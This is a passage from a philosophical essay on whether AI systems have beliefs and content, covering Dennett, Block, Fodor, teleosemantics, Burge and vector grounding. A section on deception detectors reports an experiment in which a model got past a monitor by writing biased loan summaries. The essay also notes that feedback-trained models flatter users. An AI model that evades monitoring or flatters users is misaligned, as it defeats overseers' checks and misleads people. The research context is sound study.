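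P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

Here is a simple example of the reasoning. A toy robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and there is a charger four squares to its east. It moves east four times. Suppose that a robot seeking the charger would make the right move with probability 0.9 each time, whereas one moving at random would make it with probability 0.25. Then

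P(moves | seeks charger) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656

P(moves | random) = 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.0039

The moves favour the goal hypothesis by about 168 to 1. An observer who initially thought random movement was a thousand times more likely would still favour random movement, but only by about 6 to 1. This is one reason *Agents and Devices* treats the question as relative to the observer. Observers start with different background knowledge, and some can apply a given stance more efficiently than others.

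But the robot might instead contain a stored list of moves, "east, east, east, east". If so, the probability of the observed moves is 1, so they favour the list over the goal by about 1.5 to 1. The large number showed only that seeking the charger explains the moves better than chance does, so it gave no reason to prefer a goal to a list.

One could object that the list was chosen to fit the moves. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible lists of four moves, and if the observer had considered them all equally likely beforehand, the hypothesis that the robot follows some list would explain the moves no better than random movement would. But she may not consider them equally likely, since a toymaker is more likely to store "east" four times than a jumble. Moving the charger is a better test. If it is now four squares to the north and the robot goes north four times, the list is refuted and the goal hypothesis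 has passed another test. This is why it matters that Dennett asks for behaviour that is predictable across many situations, not just a good fit to past behaviour.

According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) attempts a formal account of when one can attribute goals and beliefs to stochastic processes (processes that involve chance). Even with such a formula, one must still decide which rival hypotheses to consider, and someone determined to defend the stored-list explanation could always add another list for each new position of the charger.

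### Block's lookup table

Ned Block described a machine that takes this defence to its limit. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he attacked the idea that conversational intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He argued that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they processed information differently.

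To build the machine, programmers would list and store every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one side sounds like an ordinary person. Each time a judge typed a remark, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with everything typed so far and print the next line. It could discuss anything she liked, but only by looking up strings, so Block concluded that it had no intelligence of its own.

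This is a serious problem for Dennett, because someone talking to the machine could predict its replies from the intentional stance as well as she could predict a person's. It doesn't help him much that nobody could build the machine. With only ten sensible choices for each of the first hundred words, a conversation could start in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett argues that no system could cope with so many possibilities without representing things efficiently, so in practice his test puts strong demands on a believer's internal structure. But he also claims that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, and a merely possible machine is enough to refute a claim of that kind.

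Dennett's theory of patterns suggests a better reply. The machine's answers have a pattern because the programmers knew what a sensible person would say and stored only conversations with such answers. The intentional stance predicts the machine's answers for much the same reason that a reader can predict what a character in a well-written novel will do. One could then say that the beliefs behind the pattern belong to the programmers. But this makes belief depend on where a pattern comes from, which was not part of Dennett's original test.

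Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, accounts for its lack of intelligence. One obvious weakness in that behaviour is that if the programmers finished the list last year, the machine can't report who won last night's match. But neither can an intelligent person who has spent the year in a cell, so this weakness alone isn't enough to show that the machine lacks intelligence.

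A language model can't work the way Block's machine does, because even a trillion parameters couldn't store 10¹⁰⁰ conversation openings. A model that responds sensibly to new conversations must use a more compact method than looking them up. It might still rely on many shortcuts that each work only in a limited range of cases.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

The best case for applying the stance to language models comes from systems that pursue goals over time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss Smallville, a simulated town where each character consists of a language model connected to a written record of what the character has observed, planned and wanted. One character, whose description included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions in the plans. It is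 hard to explain how these conversations were related without appealing to the goal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents of this kind have beliefs and desires on any viable theory that, like Dennett's, makes belief a matter of interpretation. They note that on some such theories, a thermometer would also have beliefs. A theory can avoid this result by requiring that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

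An ordinary chatbot is harder to interpret. If a user asks about the shape of the earth, it will output that the earth is round. If she first tells it to play a member of a flat-earth society, it may well output that the earth is flat. Perhaps it believes throughout that the earth is round and is playing along. Perhaps its belief changes with the prompt, or perhaps it has no belief about the matter and only produces whatever suits the character.

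These interpretations lead to different predictions. Suppose that, without ending the game, the user asks for the quickest flight from Sydney to Santiago. If the chatbot recommends a route that makes sense only on a globe, this favours the view that it believed the earth was round all along. If it works out a route on a flat map, and does the same with shipping and time zones, this favours the view that its belief has changed. Its answers could also vary so much with the wording of the questions that no interpretation predicts them well, in which case the chatbot would have no settled belief on the subject by Dennett's test. The intentional stance can therefore handle role play, but only if the interpreter considers many answers.

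According to Freire and colleagues, Murray Shanahan and others recommend thinking of all of a model's dialogue as role play, which lets us describe its human-like output without crediting it with human properties it lacks. This helps us avoid taking a chatbot's first-person remarks at face value. But an actor playing Lady Macbeth knows she is in a theatre and remembers what her character has done. If a model literally plays a role, something in it presumably keeps track of the role too, and that looks like a state with content. If "role play" is itself an as-if attribution, it leaves open what the model represents.

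### Why deception is hard to measure

The difficulty makes deception detectors harder to test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. Testing a detector for it requires examples of models that are clearly deceptive and clearly honest, and labeling those examples requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

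They use animals to illustrate the problem. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance alone. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It could be trying to mislead its owner, or could have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would act differently if she expected something else.

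The question about the robot and its stored moves also arises for language models, where much more can be at stake. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write summaries of loan applications, which a second copy of the model used to decide who got a loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide what it was doing, or it might only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, but they think finding out would take further investigation.

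Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a fictional scenario that encourages deception. But the model may then be following an instruction to play a deceiver, without intending to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers might be honest. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, instead of for an intention to deceive, but they would still need to know what it believes. Smith and colleagues think the text that current models produce while reasoning is a sound basis for labels but may not remain one.

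Smith and colleagues conclude that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best and may be underdetermined at worst. Dennett's theory explains how it could be underdetermined. If two interpretations of a model predicted its behaviour equally well, and only one of them involved deception, there might be no fact for a deception detector to find. But Dennett would expect this only after people had tried hard to tell the two interpretations apart and failed. Smith and colleagues recommend trying to do so by changing the prompt to alter what the model apparently believes, then measuring what it does.

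### Three verdicts and a reply

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs and desires requires both robust internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models have such representations, partly on the strength of experiments that read information off a model's activations, but they find the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive. The behaviour of models in games suggests such dispositions, because it looks as if it follows a plan. But a model's outputs must be stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation of them, and their sensitivity to the prompt counts against this.

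*Going Whole Hog*, by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, makes the much bolder claim that models such as ChatGPT have the full range of beliefs, desires and intentions. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue directly from the fact that the models can answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that they have beliefs and desires, without starting from a theory of belief. An advantage of this argument is that people ordinarily do describe the models as answering questions and making suggestions. But a sceptic will say that a model "answers" questions only in the sense in which a pocket calculator does, and Block's machine would answer them very well. So the argument needs a reason to think that the description is literally true.

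David Chalmers, more cautiously, says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if one can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. A chatbot can then have a quasi-belief that Paris is in France whether or not it has a real one. Dennett would count a system with a rich enough set of quasi-beliefs as a believer, while Horgan and Tienson would say that a system that has never had any experience has only quasi-beliefs. The term lets them agree about how the chatbot behaves while they argue about whether it has real beliefs. It doesn't help with role play, though, since one still has to decide which interpretation of the chatbot is right.

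Freire and colleagues aren't persuaded that any of this shows real intentionality. They point out that models can become less accurate in long conversations. They add that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that users are right to see a mind in a model, because better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect. The effect is named after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychiatrist so well that its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. They think claims about artificial intentionality need support beyond the convenience of intentional language.

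They are right that an impression of understanding is poor evidence, but Dennett's test relies on predictions instead. As Block explains, ELIZA looked for key words, and a remark containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Someone who took it for an attentive listener would soon make bad predictions, since it might give the same reply to "My father is a prime number." A current model would probably question that remark. Better performance can deceive more people, but it can also be a real difference in what the system does. We can check which by trying to predict its responses to unusual inputs.

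Freire and colleagues could accept all this and still say that successful prediction isn't enough. Block's machine is a good reason to say so, because it would pass every such test. But they would then need to say what else a state must have to be about something, without ruling out people's mental states.

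## Theories that explain content without a mind to confer it

Block's machine suggests that a state needs more than the right effects on behaviour to be about something. Since the 1980s several philosophers have looked for what else it needs in its causes, its history, or its relations to other states. Their theories require neither experience nor an interpreter, so if one of them is true and a machine meets its condition, the machine has original content. A simple test case is a thermostat, and a harder one is an image classifier, a neural network trained on labelled photographs until it outputs "cow" for most pictures of cows.

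### Signals that leave no doubt

Dretske started from information, and in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he set much the same standard for it as for indication. A signal carries the information that something is so only if this wasn't already certain and the signal, given some background conditions, makes it certain.

Few everyday signals do this. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off on 99 per cent of nights when there is smoke and on 5 per cent of nights when there isn't, and that there is smoke on 1 per cent of nights. Over 10,000 nights, it will sound on 99 of the 100 smoky ones and on 495 of the other 9,900. So

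P(smoke | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17

When a smoke alarm sounds, the chance of smoke is only about 17 per cent, so by Dretske's standard the alarm doesn't carry the information that there is smoke. Yet it seems to mean smoke, since people call it a false alarm when steam from the shower sets it off.

Dretske had a reason for not lowering the standard below certainty. He thought that if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A should carry the information that C. If each link in a chain only had to make the next one 95 per cent likely, then after fourteen links the last could be less likely than not. It also isn't enough for a signal to raise a probability, since the alarm also makes it more likely that someone has just had a shower.

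The bend in a thermostat's metal strip makes the strip's own temperature certain, at least while the metal is sound, but not the room's, because someone may be holding a candle under the strip. One could include the absence of candles in the background conditions, but then the strip is never wrong about the room within those conditions, and outside them it carries no information about the room. The same dilemma arises for the classifier. If 3 per cent of the pictures it labels "cow" show something else, the label doesn't make it certain that a picture shows a cow. If the background conditions exclude those pictures, the classifier's "cow" label is never wrong within those conditions.

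### A horse on a dark night

Fodor called the underlying difficulty the disjunction problem. Cows usually cause a farmer's "cow" thoughts, but a horse on a dark night may cause them too. If a thought means whatever reliably causes it, then the farmer's thought means *cow or horse on a dark night*, and it is true of the horse. Such a theory cannot explain how a thought could be mistaken, because it counts every cause of a mistake as part of the thought's content.

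Fodor's solution was asymmetric dependence. His conditions for a state to mean *cow* are roughly these:

1. It is a law that cows cause the state.
2. Some other things, such as horses on dark nights, also cause it.
3. The other things cause it only because cows do, and cows would still cause it even if the other things didn't.

A farmer takes a horse for a cow because it looks like one in the dark. If he learned to recognise horses at night, cows would still make him think of cows. But if cows stopped making him think of cows, horses in the dark presumably would stop too. So his thought means *cow*, and he is mistaken when a horse causes it.

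This partly works for the classifier. Engineers could retrain it on night-time pictures of horses, and it would still label cows correctly. However, cows affect the classifier only by producing certain patterns of pixels. If farmers painted all their cows green, real cows might no longer trigger "cow", but the old patterns still would. The link with cows seems to depend on the link with the patterns, and if so, the state means *such-and-such a pattern*.

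Fodor's answer in the human case was that no definite set of stimulations connects cows with thoughts about cows. A person may think of a cow because she sees one, hears it moo or notices a hoofprint, and the list is open-ended. A classifier receives everything through the same grid of pixels, so the set of patterns that trigger "cow" is enormous but fixed. The case for a thermostat is weaker still. A cold room and an ice cube both affect its strip only by cooling it, and the ice cube's effect doesn't depend on the cold room's, so the strip's state could at most be about its own temperature.

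Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for content, so a machine that fails them might still have content. A more serious complaint is that he doesn't explain why one causal link should depend on another. In Dennett's vending machine, slugs work only because quarters do, but that is because the owner would replace a machine that stopped taking quarters, whether or not it still took slugs. The dependence comes from the owner's purposes, which the theory was supposed to do without.

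### What a state is for

Teleosemantics tries to explain error in terms of functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the dominant account of functions in the 2025 revision of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first posted in 2023. On this account, the function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals still have hearts. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump. Similarly, an animal's state might be supposed to occur when food is nearby, and be wrong if it occurs when there is none.

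A signal can mean something even if it is usually wrong. Ruth Millikan gives the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn one another of danger. Most of the slaps may be false alarms, because diving for no reason does a beaver little harm, while failing to dive can kill it. A slap still means danger because the slaps that warned of real danger are the reason beavers slap the water today.

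Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about which part of the history matters. The usual example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, including pellets an experimenter throws past it.

Millikan holds that a state's content depends on its consumers, the mechanisms that use it. A state means C if C had to be true for those mechanisms to do their job in the way that explains why they survived. The frog's tongue and stomach did their job only when they got food, so the frog's state means *food there*, and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

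For Neander, the content depends on what the sensory system has the function of responding to. Selection favoured frogs whose visual cells responded to small, dark, moving things, since in a pond these were usually flies. So the state means *small, dark, moving thing there*, and the frog represents the pellet correctly even though it isn't food. The state would be wrong if an electrode made the cells fire when nothing was there. Neander thought this fitted the way neuroscientists explain vision, by the features that cells pick out. Millikan's version better explains why the frog's behaviour keeps it alive.

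The two versions also disagree about the candle. Manufacturers still make thermostats because earlier ones heated cold rooms. If that counts as selection, then on Millikan's version the closed contact means that the room is cold, because the boiler benefits the householder only when the room is cold. A candle that opens the contact in a freezing room has therefore caused an error. On Neander's version, the strip's function is to respond to its own temperature, and it has done so correctly. In the classifier, the later layers consume the earlier layers' output, but whether any of that output is about cows depends on what training selected it for.

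### Swampman

Teleosemantics makes content depend on the past, which gives it a strange consequence in a case Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing beside it. It reduces him to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical duplicate. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought that it couldn't recognise the friends, whom it had never met, or mean anything by its words. Teleosemantics has the even less believable implication that nothing in Swampman represents a puddle when it steps round one, because none of its states has a function yet.

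Millikan and Neander reply that they are describing what representation is, not what people would say about imaginary cases. Someone can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O, and that is no objection to chemistry. The reply would be more convincing if history helped explain what a creature does now. The same kind of brain events make Davidson and Swampman avoid a puddle. History explains only why Davidson has a brain whose states correspond so well to puddles, which in Swampman is an accident.

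Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same consequence for machines. They imagine a language model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one exactly. The two would produce the same text, but the untrained model's states wouldn't be about anything, since nothing would make some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a little training would start to give its states functions. They also imagine a model trained only to predict text that happens to end up with the same values as one trained further on people's ratings. The first model would have whatever content text prediction can provide, but none that depends on the ratings.

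### Maps that something uses

Another family of theories relies on structural correspondence, a match between relations among internal states and relations among things in the world. If f pairs each internal state with a thing, the correspondence holds when

whenever a bears relation R to b, f(a) bears relation S to f(b)

On a town map, R is the distance between two dots and S is the distance between two buildings.

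Such matches are too easy to find. Any four jars of different weights can be paired with any four towns at different latitudes, the heaviest jar with the northernmost town, the next heaviest with the next northernmost, and so on. "Heavier than" among the jars then matches "north of" among the towns, but nobody would say the jars represent the towns. Philosophers have known about this problem since at least 1928, when Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell.

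Shea therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. The relation among the internal states must affect what the system does with them, and the relation among the things in the world must matter to the task. In a rat's hippocampus, cells that activate one another tend to be cells for neighbouring places. Before the rat sets off through a maze, these cells sometimes fire in sequences that match possible routes, and the rat seems to use the sequences to choose its route. If the links between the cells no longer matched the layout of the maze, the rat would plan routes that ran into walls.

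In a thermostat, the metal strip bends more at higher temperatures, so the order of the bends matches the order of the temperatures. But the device uses only whether the contact is open or closed, so it exploits hardly any of that order. A classifier may exploit more. If its vectors for cows are closer to those for horses than to those for lorries, and its last layer relies on those distances to choose a label, then it exploits a similarity among animals. A match that researchers can find but the network doesn't use would not be enough for representation.

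### What training selects

Shea's theory gives training a central place. It holds that content comes from whichever correlation or correspondence explains how a system achieves the outcomes that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. A trained network has learned, or has gone through something similar.

The usual training procedure doesn't choose the best of many networks and breed from them. It takes a single network, works out how a tiny change in each weight (each adjustable number) would affect the loss, which is a measure of error, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

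new weight = old weight − η × ∂loss/∂weight

Here η is the step size. Training still resembles natural selection in the way that matters for teleosemantics. A trained classifier has a certain internal state partly because similar states lowered the loss earlier in training.

It is harder to say what the state was selected for. The classifier's loss on each photograph is −log P(label | photograph), so training rewards agreement with the labels. The labels are mostly accurate, so agreeing with them usually requires telling cows from other things. But if every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, a state that responded to grass would also have lowered the loss. If the state was useful because it responded to grass, Shea's theory implies that it represents grass. The internal state would then be correct even when the network wrongly outputs "cow" for an empty meadow.

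This is also why the designers' purposes don't determine what a network represents. The developers wanted a cow detector and may have got a grass detector. Nor does their choice of loss function show that any function the network has derives from them. Shepherds have chosen which dogs to breed for centuries, but a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't need a shepherd's interpretation to be about the sheep. The shepherds decided which results to reward, and the breeding produced states that they never thought about. Training a network also rewards chosen results and can produce states that its developers never thought about.

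Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post about their paper, raised a better objection. Engineers also tune PID controllers, simple devices that keep an oven or a motor at a set value by responding to the size, duration and rate of change of any error. Engineers choose a controller's settings because those settings guide successful behaviour, and training selects a network's settings for the same reason. Kryszak asks why it should matter that people shape the controller with almost full understanding and the network more haphazardly.

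One way to distinguish a trained network from a simple oven controller is by why their internal states are there. An engineer puts a signal in the controller because she knows it varies with the oven's temperature, so her knowledge helps explain why it is there. In a trained network, a state can persist because of its own relation to the world, even if nobody has noticed that relation. This difference is real, but it doesn't exclude every simple device from having content. A controller could tune itself by trial and error, and a teleosemanticist would probably have to grant it a little content. Burge thinks that content this easy to acquire isn't representation at all.

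### From symbols to vectors

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning for the system itself, when the system manipulates them only by their shapes. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. He proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. The system would need iconic representations, which preserve the shape of what reaches its sensors, and categorical representations, which pick out the features that members of a category share. It could then combine the grounded symbols into new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, a system that learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Harnad expected neural networks to do the categorising.

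Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, doubts that the gap between symbols and meaning was ever this wide. He argues that even a system that mechanically follows rules has to identify each symbol and keep track of its position, and he calls these identifications "minimal semantic contents". But they provide at most content about symbols, since a printing press could distinguish every letter without representing anything about zebras.

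Language models work with vectors instead of symbols, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this makes no difference to the problem. Mathematical relations to other vectors don't connect a vector to the world any more than being defined by other words connects a word to it. They call this the vector grounding problem and illustrate it with a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut, so "coconut" in its messages seems to mean something only to the castaways.

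Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that writers have called grounding. Applied to a system's representation of dogs, they are:

- Referential grounding connects the representation to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they adjust to each other until they use "dog" in the same way.
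- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They think that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to further representations. A database of facts about dogs consists of words or symbols, so someone still has to explain what makes those about dogs. In the first version of their paper, they point out that indefinitely many networks of words are coherent, so coherence alone can't explain why one of them fits our world. Logical words such as "and" are the exception, because their relations to other expressions may fully determine their meaning.

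The argument slightly oversimplifies Harnad's view. He wanted the categorical representations to pick out horses through sensors, which connects them with horses as well as with images. But it is fair to ask what makes such a representation about horses rather than about a pattern on the sensor, which is the same difficulty Fodor had with the pixels.

### How text might connect a model with the world

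The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) holds that an internal state is referentially grounded if it meets two conditions. It must stand in the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the claim that a model inherits its words from people who used them to refer explains how those words are connected to earlier uses. The two conditions instead concern the model's vectors, which nobody had used before.

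Coelho Mollo and Millière think the causal condition is easy to meet. People write about what they have seen and done, so the world affects what they write. Even the order of words often follows the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". The causal chain from the world to a language model passes through people, but so do many of the chains behind human thought. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can still think about it because they have heard or read about it.

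Dretske's requirement of certainty can't be met here, since such chains are long and the internet contains many errors. The condition has to be weaker, requiring only that a state's occurrence correlates with how things are. A follower of Harnad would add that someone who learns about uranium from a book already understands "metal", "heavy" and "dangerous", partly from experience. A text-only model has no such starting point. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that the models' complete reliance on human intermediaries is "a substantial difference from the biological case".

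The selection condition is harder to meet, because a language model initially learns only to predict the next token. If its states have no other function, whether they succeed depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function and argue that the model may also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. Similarly, a frog's visual cells have the proximate function of firing in certain patterns and an ultimate function of helping the frog catch flies.

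Their clearest source of such functions is training on human feedback. A second model often learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the training scores. If people judge answers only by factual accuracy, training makes true answers more probable than false ones, and internal states that help produce true answers persist because they carry information about the facts. If such a state later leads the model to output something false, it has failed at what training selected it for. The model needn't be very accurate for this to work, just as the beaver needn't be.

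The argument from text prediction alone is more tentative. People can describe the same situation in very many ways. A model could memorise many of these descriptions, but it would need less capacity to track the situation and work out from it what people would write. So training that rewards compact solutions may select states that track situations. This is most plausible in narrow tasks with strict rules, such as predicting legal moves in a board game, where the position determines what can come next. Researchers have found such states in a model trained on transcripts of Othello games. The situation constrains the next word much less in open-ended conversation.

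They also suggest that a prompt can briefly set a standard of correctness that depends on the world. If a user gives a model several colour names with their computer-screen codes and then asks for the code for cyan, the right answer depends on the colour. The model's weights don't change, but according to some research its processing of the examples resembles a step of training. The function would disappear when the task ended.

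Their main argument has relied on human feedback since 2023, when they thought that models trained without it were less obvious candidates for having content. In the 2025 revision they added a separate argument based on text prediction, which they restricted to limited domains and called more controversial.

### Whose success?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics is less convincing when applied to language models than to frogs. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas a language model that produces a false answer is penalized only if a rater disapproves. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from the raters.

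Suppose the people rating a model's answers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will reward that answer, and training will strengthen the states that produce it. Those states are malfunctioning if their function is to produce true answers, but working perfectly if their function is to produce answers that raters approve of. Developers have found that models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with users and flatter them, which suggests that approval sometimes explains more of what training strengthens than truth does.

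Animals learn from proxies too. A rat that returns to a feeder because the pellets taste sweet is learning from their taste, not their nutritional value, so a proxy doesn't automatically prevent a state from being about food. But the rat's liking for sweetness evolved because sweet things fed its ancestors, whereas the raters' approval rests only on what the raters know. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they want to show that a model's content doesn't depend on interpretation, and a state can get its function from what the raters knew without anyone interpreting it now.

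The objection is also weaker when the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. If developers reward a model only when its code passes a test, code that looks convincing but fails the test gets no reward. The states that this training selects concern whether programs work, which is a fact about computers rather than raters, though it is a small part of the world.

Cojocariu's own view is much more radical: grounding starts with an organism's felt encounters with things, before any language, and a cat that stalks a mouse is in touch with it without representing it at all. No language-based test could then tell a grounded model from one that is merely very good with words. But this view gives up the idea that the cat could be wrong about where the mouse is, which is a lot to give up to exclude language models.

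The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has objected that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything, since it isn't what makes the models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, because quite simple animals have states with content. This is a good answer, but their argument has an odd result that they partly accept. Feedback gives functions only to states that it helped to preserve. If raters often checked answers about Paris but never about a certain village in the Alps, the model's states might be about Paris but not about the village, even if it answered questions about both equally well.

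A deeper difficulty is that they set aside worries about exactly what a state represents, which they consider misplaced if theories of content are treated as scientific theories. They can perhaps ignore whether a state represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. But their conclusion depends on a question of the same kind, namely whether a state is about Paris, what people write about Paris, or what raters will accept. To settle it, researchers would need cases where the facts, what people write, and what raters will accept differ, such as a widely repeated falsehood that the model has the evidence to correct.

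### Cameras, arms and alien contents

If selection matters this much, visual input matters less than it seems to. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with their captions. It connects words with images, so it has some sensorimotor grounding. But its training rewarded only correct matching, and they doubt that this selected for states about the things in the photographs. On their view, attaching an image system to a finished language model doesn't add reference either, though the combination keeps whatever reference the language model already had.

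The first version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper illustrates this with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model that learned to predict these recordings would connect the word "football" with kicks and cheering crowds, but it would still be predicting the next item in a sequence that other beings had produced. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the recordings would give it far more information about the world than text could. Their argument from text prediction might therefore seem to apply even better to this model, since keeping track of footballs would surely help it predict what footballers see.

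Robots that learn from the results of their own movements differ from chatbots. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that train on images, language and records of a robot's joints and actions together. Some states in such a model persist because they help it choose actions that change the world in the required way. If a gripper closes on a cup only when a certain state correctly represents the cup's position, then human approval isn't needed as a substitute for success, and the robot is closer to the frog than a chatbot is.

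These theories also raise the possibility that an artificial agent's states have contents alien to us. Training preserves whatever lowers the loss, which needn't match any distinction that people make. A robot might have a state that occurs for cups, door handles and some kinds of fruit because its gripper approaches them all at the same angle. The state could represent the object in front of the robot correctly or incorrectly, even if no human language has a word for what it represents.

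## When sensing becomes perceiving

On a teleosemantic theory, an oven controller that tunes itself by trial and error probably has a little content. Tyler Burge thinks such theories attribute content too readily. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that much of what even living things do with their senses isn't representation. An amoeba's reaction to light is useful to it, but a state that merely covaries reliably with something and has a use is information registration. In *Perception* (2022), Burge describes perceiving as the most primitive type of representational mind, and he thinks it requires more than that.

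### Why a useful signal isn't enough

In *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, Gross describes Burge's account of how salmon find their breeding grounds. A salmon's head moves from side to side as it swims, so the fish samples the water on each side for chemical traces from its earlier journey to the sea. It then steers towards the side with more of them. The salmon's internal state usefully covaries with the direction of the breeding ground. But the sampling and steering explain the whole journey without the further claim that the state means *home is that way*, so Burge doesn't count the state as a representation.

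Burge's rule is that a state has content only if our best explanations need to mention that content. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts an anatomical continuum from the amoeba to human vision. He thinks the accuracy conditions one can contrive for plants and thermostats would be trivial, because they would not help explain what the plant or the thermostat does.

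Burge also argues directly against teleosemantics. Suppose an animal's predator detector often goes off when no predator is around, and responding to these false alarms makes the animal stronger and more agile. Since the alarms are inaccurate but benefit the animal, Burge concludes that inaccuracy can't just be a failure of biological function. Millikan could answer that present usefulness doesn't matter on her theory, since a beaver's tail slap means danger because of what earlier slaps achieved. This answer handles the occasional lucky false alarm. It works less well if the exercise has helped the species for so long that it partly explains why the detector survives. It isn't clear that her theory would then count an alarm with no predator around as an error.

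### One image, many scenes

Burge thinks that explanations start to need content when a sensory system gets more out of its input than the input contains. The light that reaches an eye forms a flat image, and infinitely many arrangements of objects could have produced it. This is the underdetermination problem. It is easiest to see with size. Someone of height h at a distance d fills an angle of about

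θ = 2 arctan(h / 2d)

A person 1.8 metres tall fills about 10 degrees of the visual field at 10 metres and about 5 degrees at 20. A child 0.9 metres tall also fills about 5 degrees at 10 metres, because the angle depends only on the ratio of height to distance. A system that reports the first person's height as 1.8 metres at both distances must therefore be using information about distance as well as the angle.

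Often the system has to rely on an assumption. If a camera is 1.5 metres above a road, the system might assume that the road is flat and that people stand on it, so the lower someone's feet are in the picture, the closer she must be. This works well until a 0.9-metre child stands 10 metres away on a 0.75-metre wall that blends into the road. Her outline then covers exactly the same part of the picture as that of a 1.8-metre adult standing on the road 20 metres away, so the system will wrongly report an adult.

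Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a feature as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, explain why this capacity seems to involve accuracy conditions. The same assumptions that explain a visual system's successes also explain its illusions. For example, the amount of light reaching the eye from a grey surface depends on both the surface and the lighting. According to one theory, the visual system treats the brightest surface in view as white and works out the other shades relative to it. This rule is usually good enough, but it produces a wide range of illusions.

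Fairly simple animals have constancies too. Adams and Maher report in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that early researchers thought certain cells made a frog snap at any small, dark spot that moved across its retina. Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot from a large, distant object but do respond to a large spot from a small, nearby one. The frog seems to respond to the object's actual size. Burge thinks this process is automatic and requires no reasoning, and that the frog no more represents the process's rules than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. He holds that constancy is sufficient for perception and conjectures that it is also necessary.

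### Seeing distance without constancy

Ganson and colleagues argue that it isn't necessary. When someone looks at a nearby object, her eyes turn inwards. If they are a distance b apart and their lines of sight meet at an angle γ, then the object's distance is

d = b / (2 tan(γ/2))

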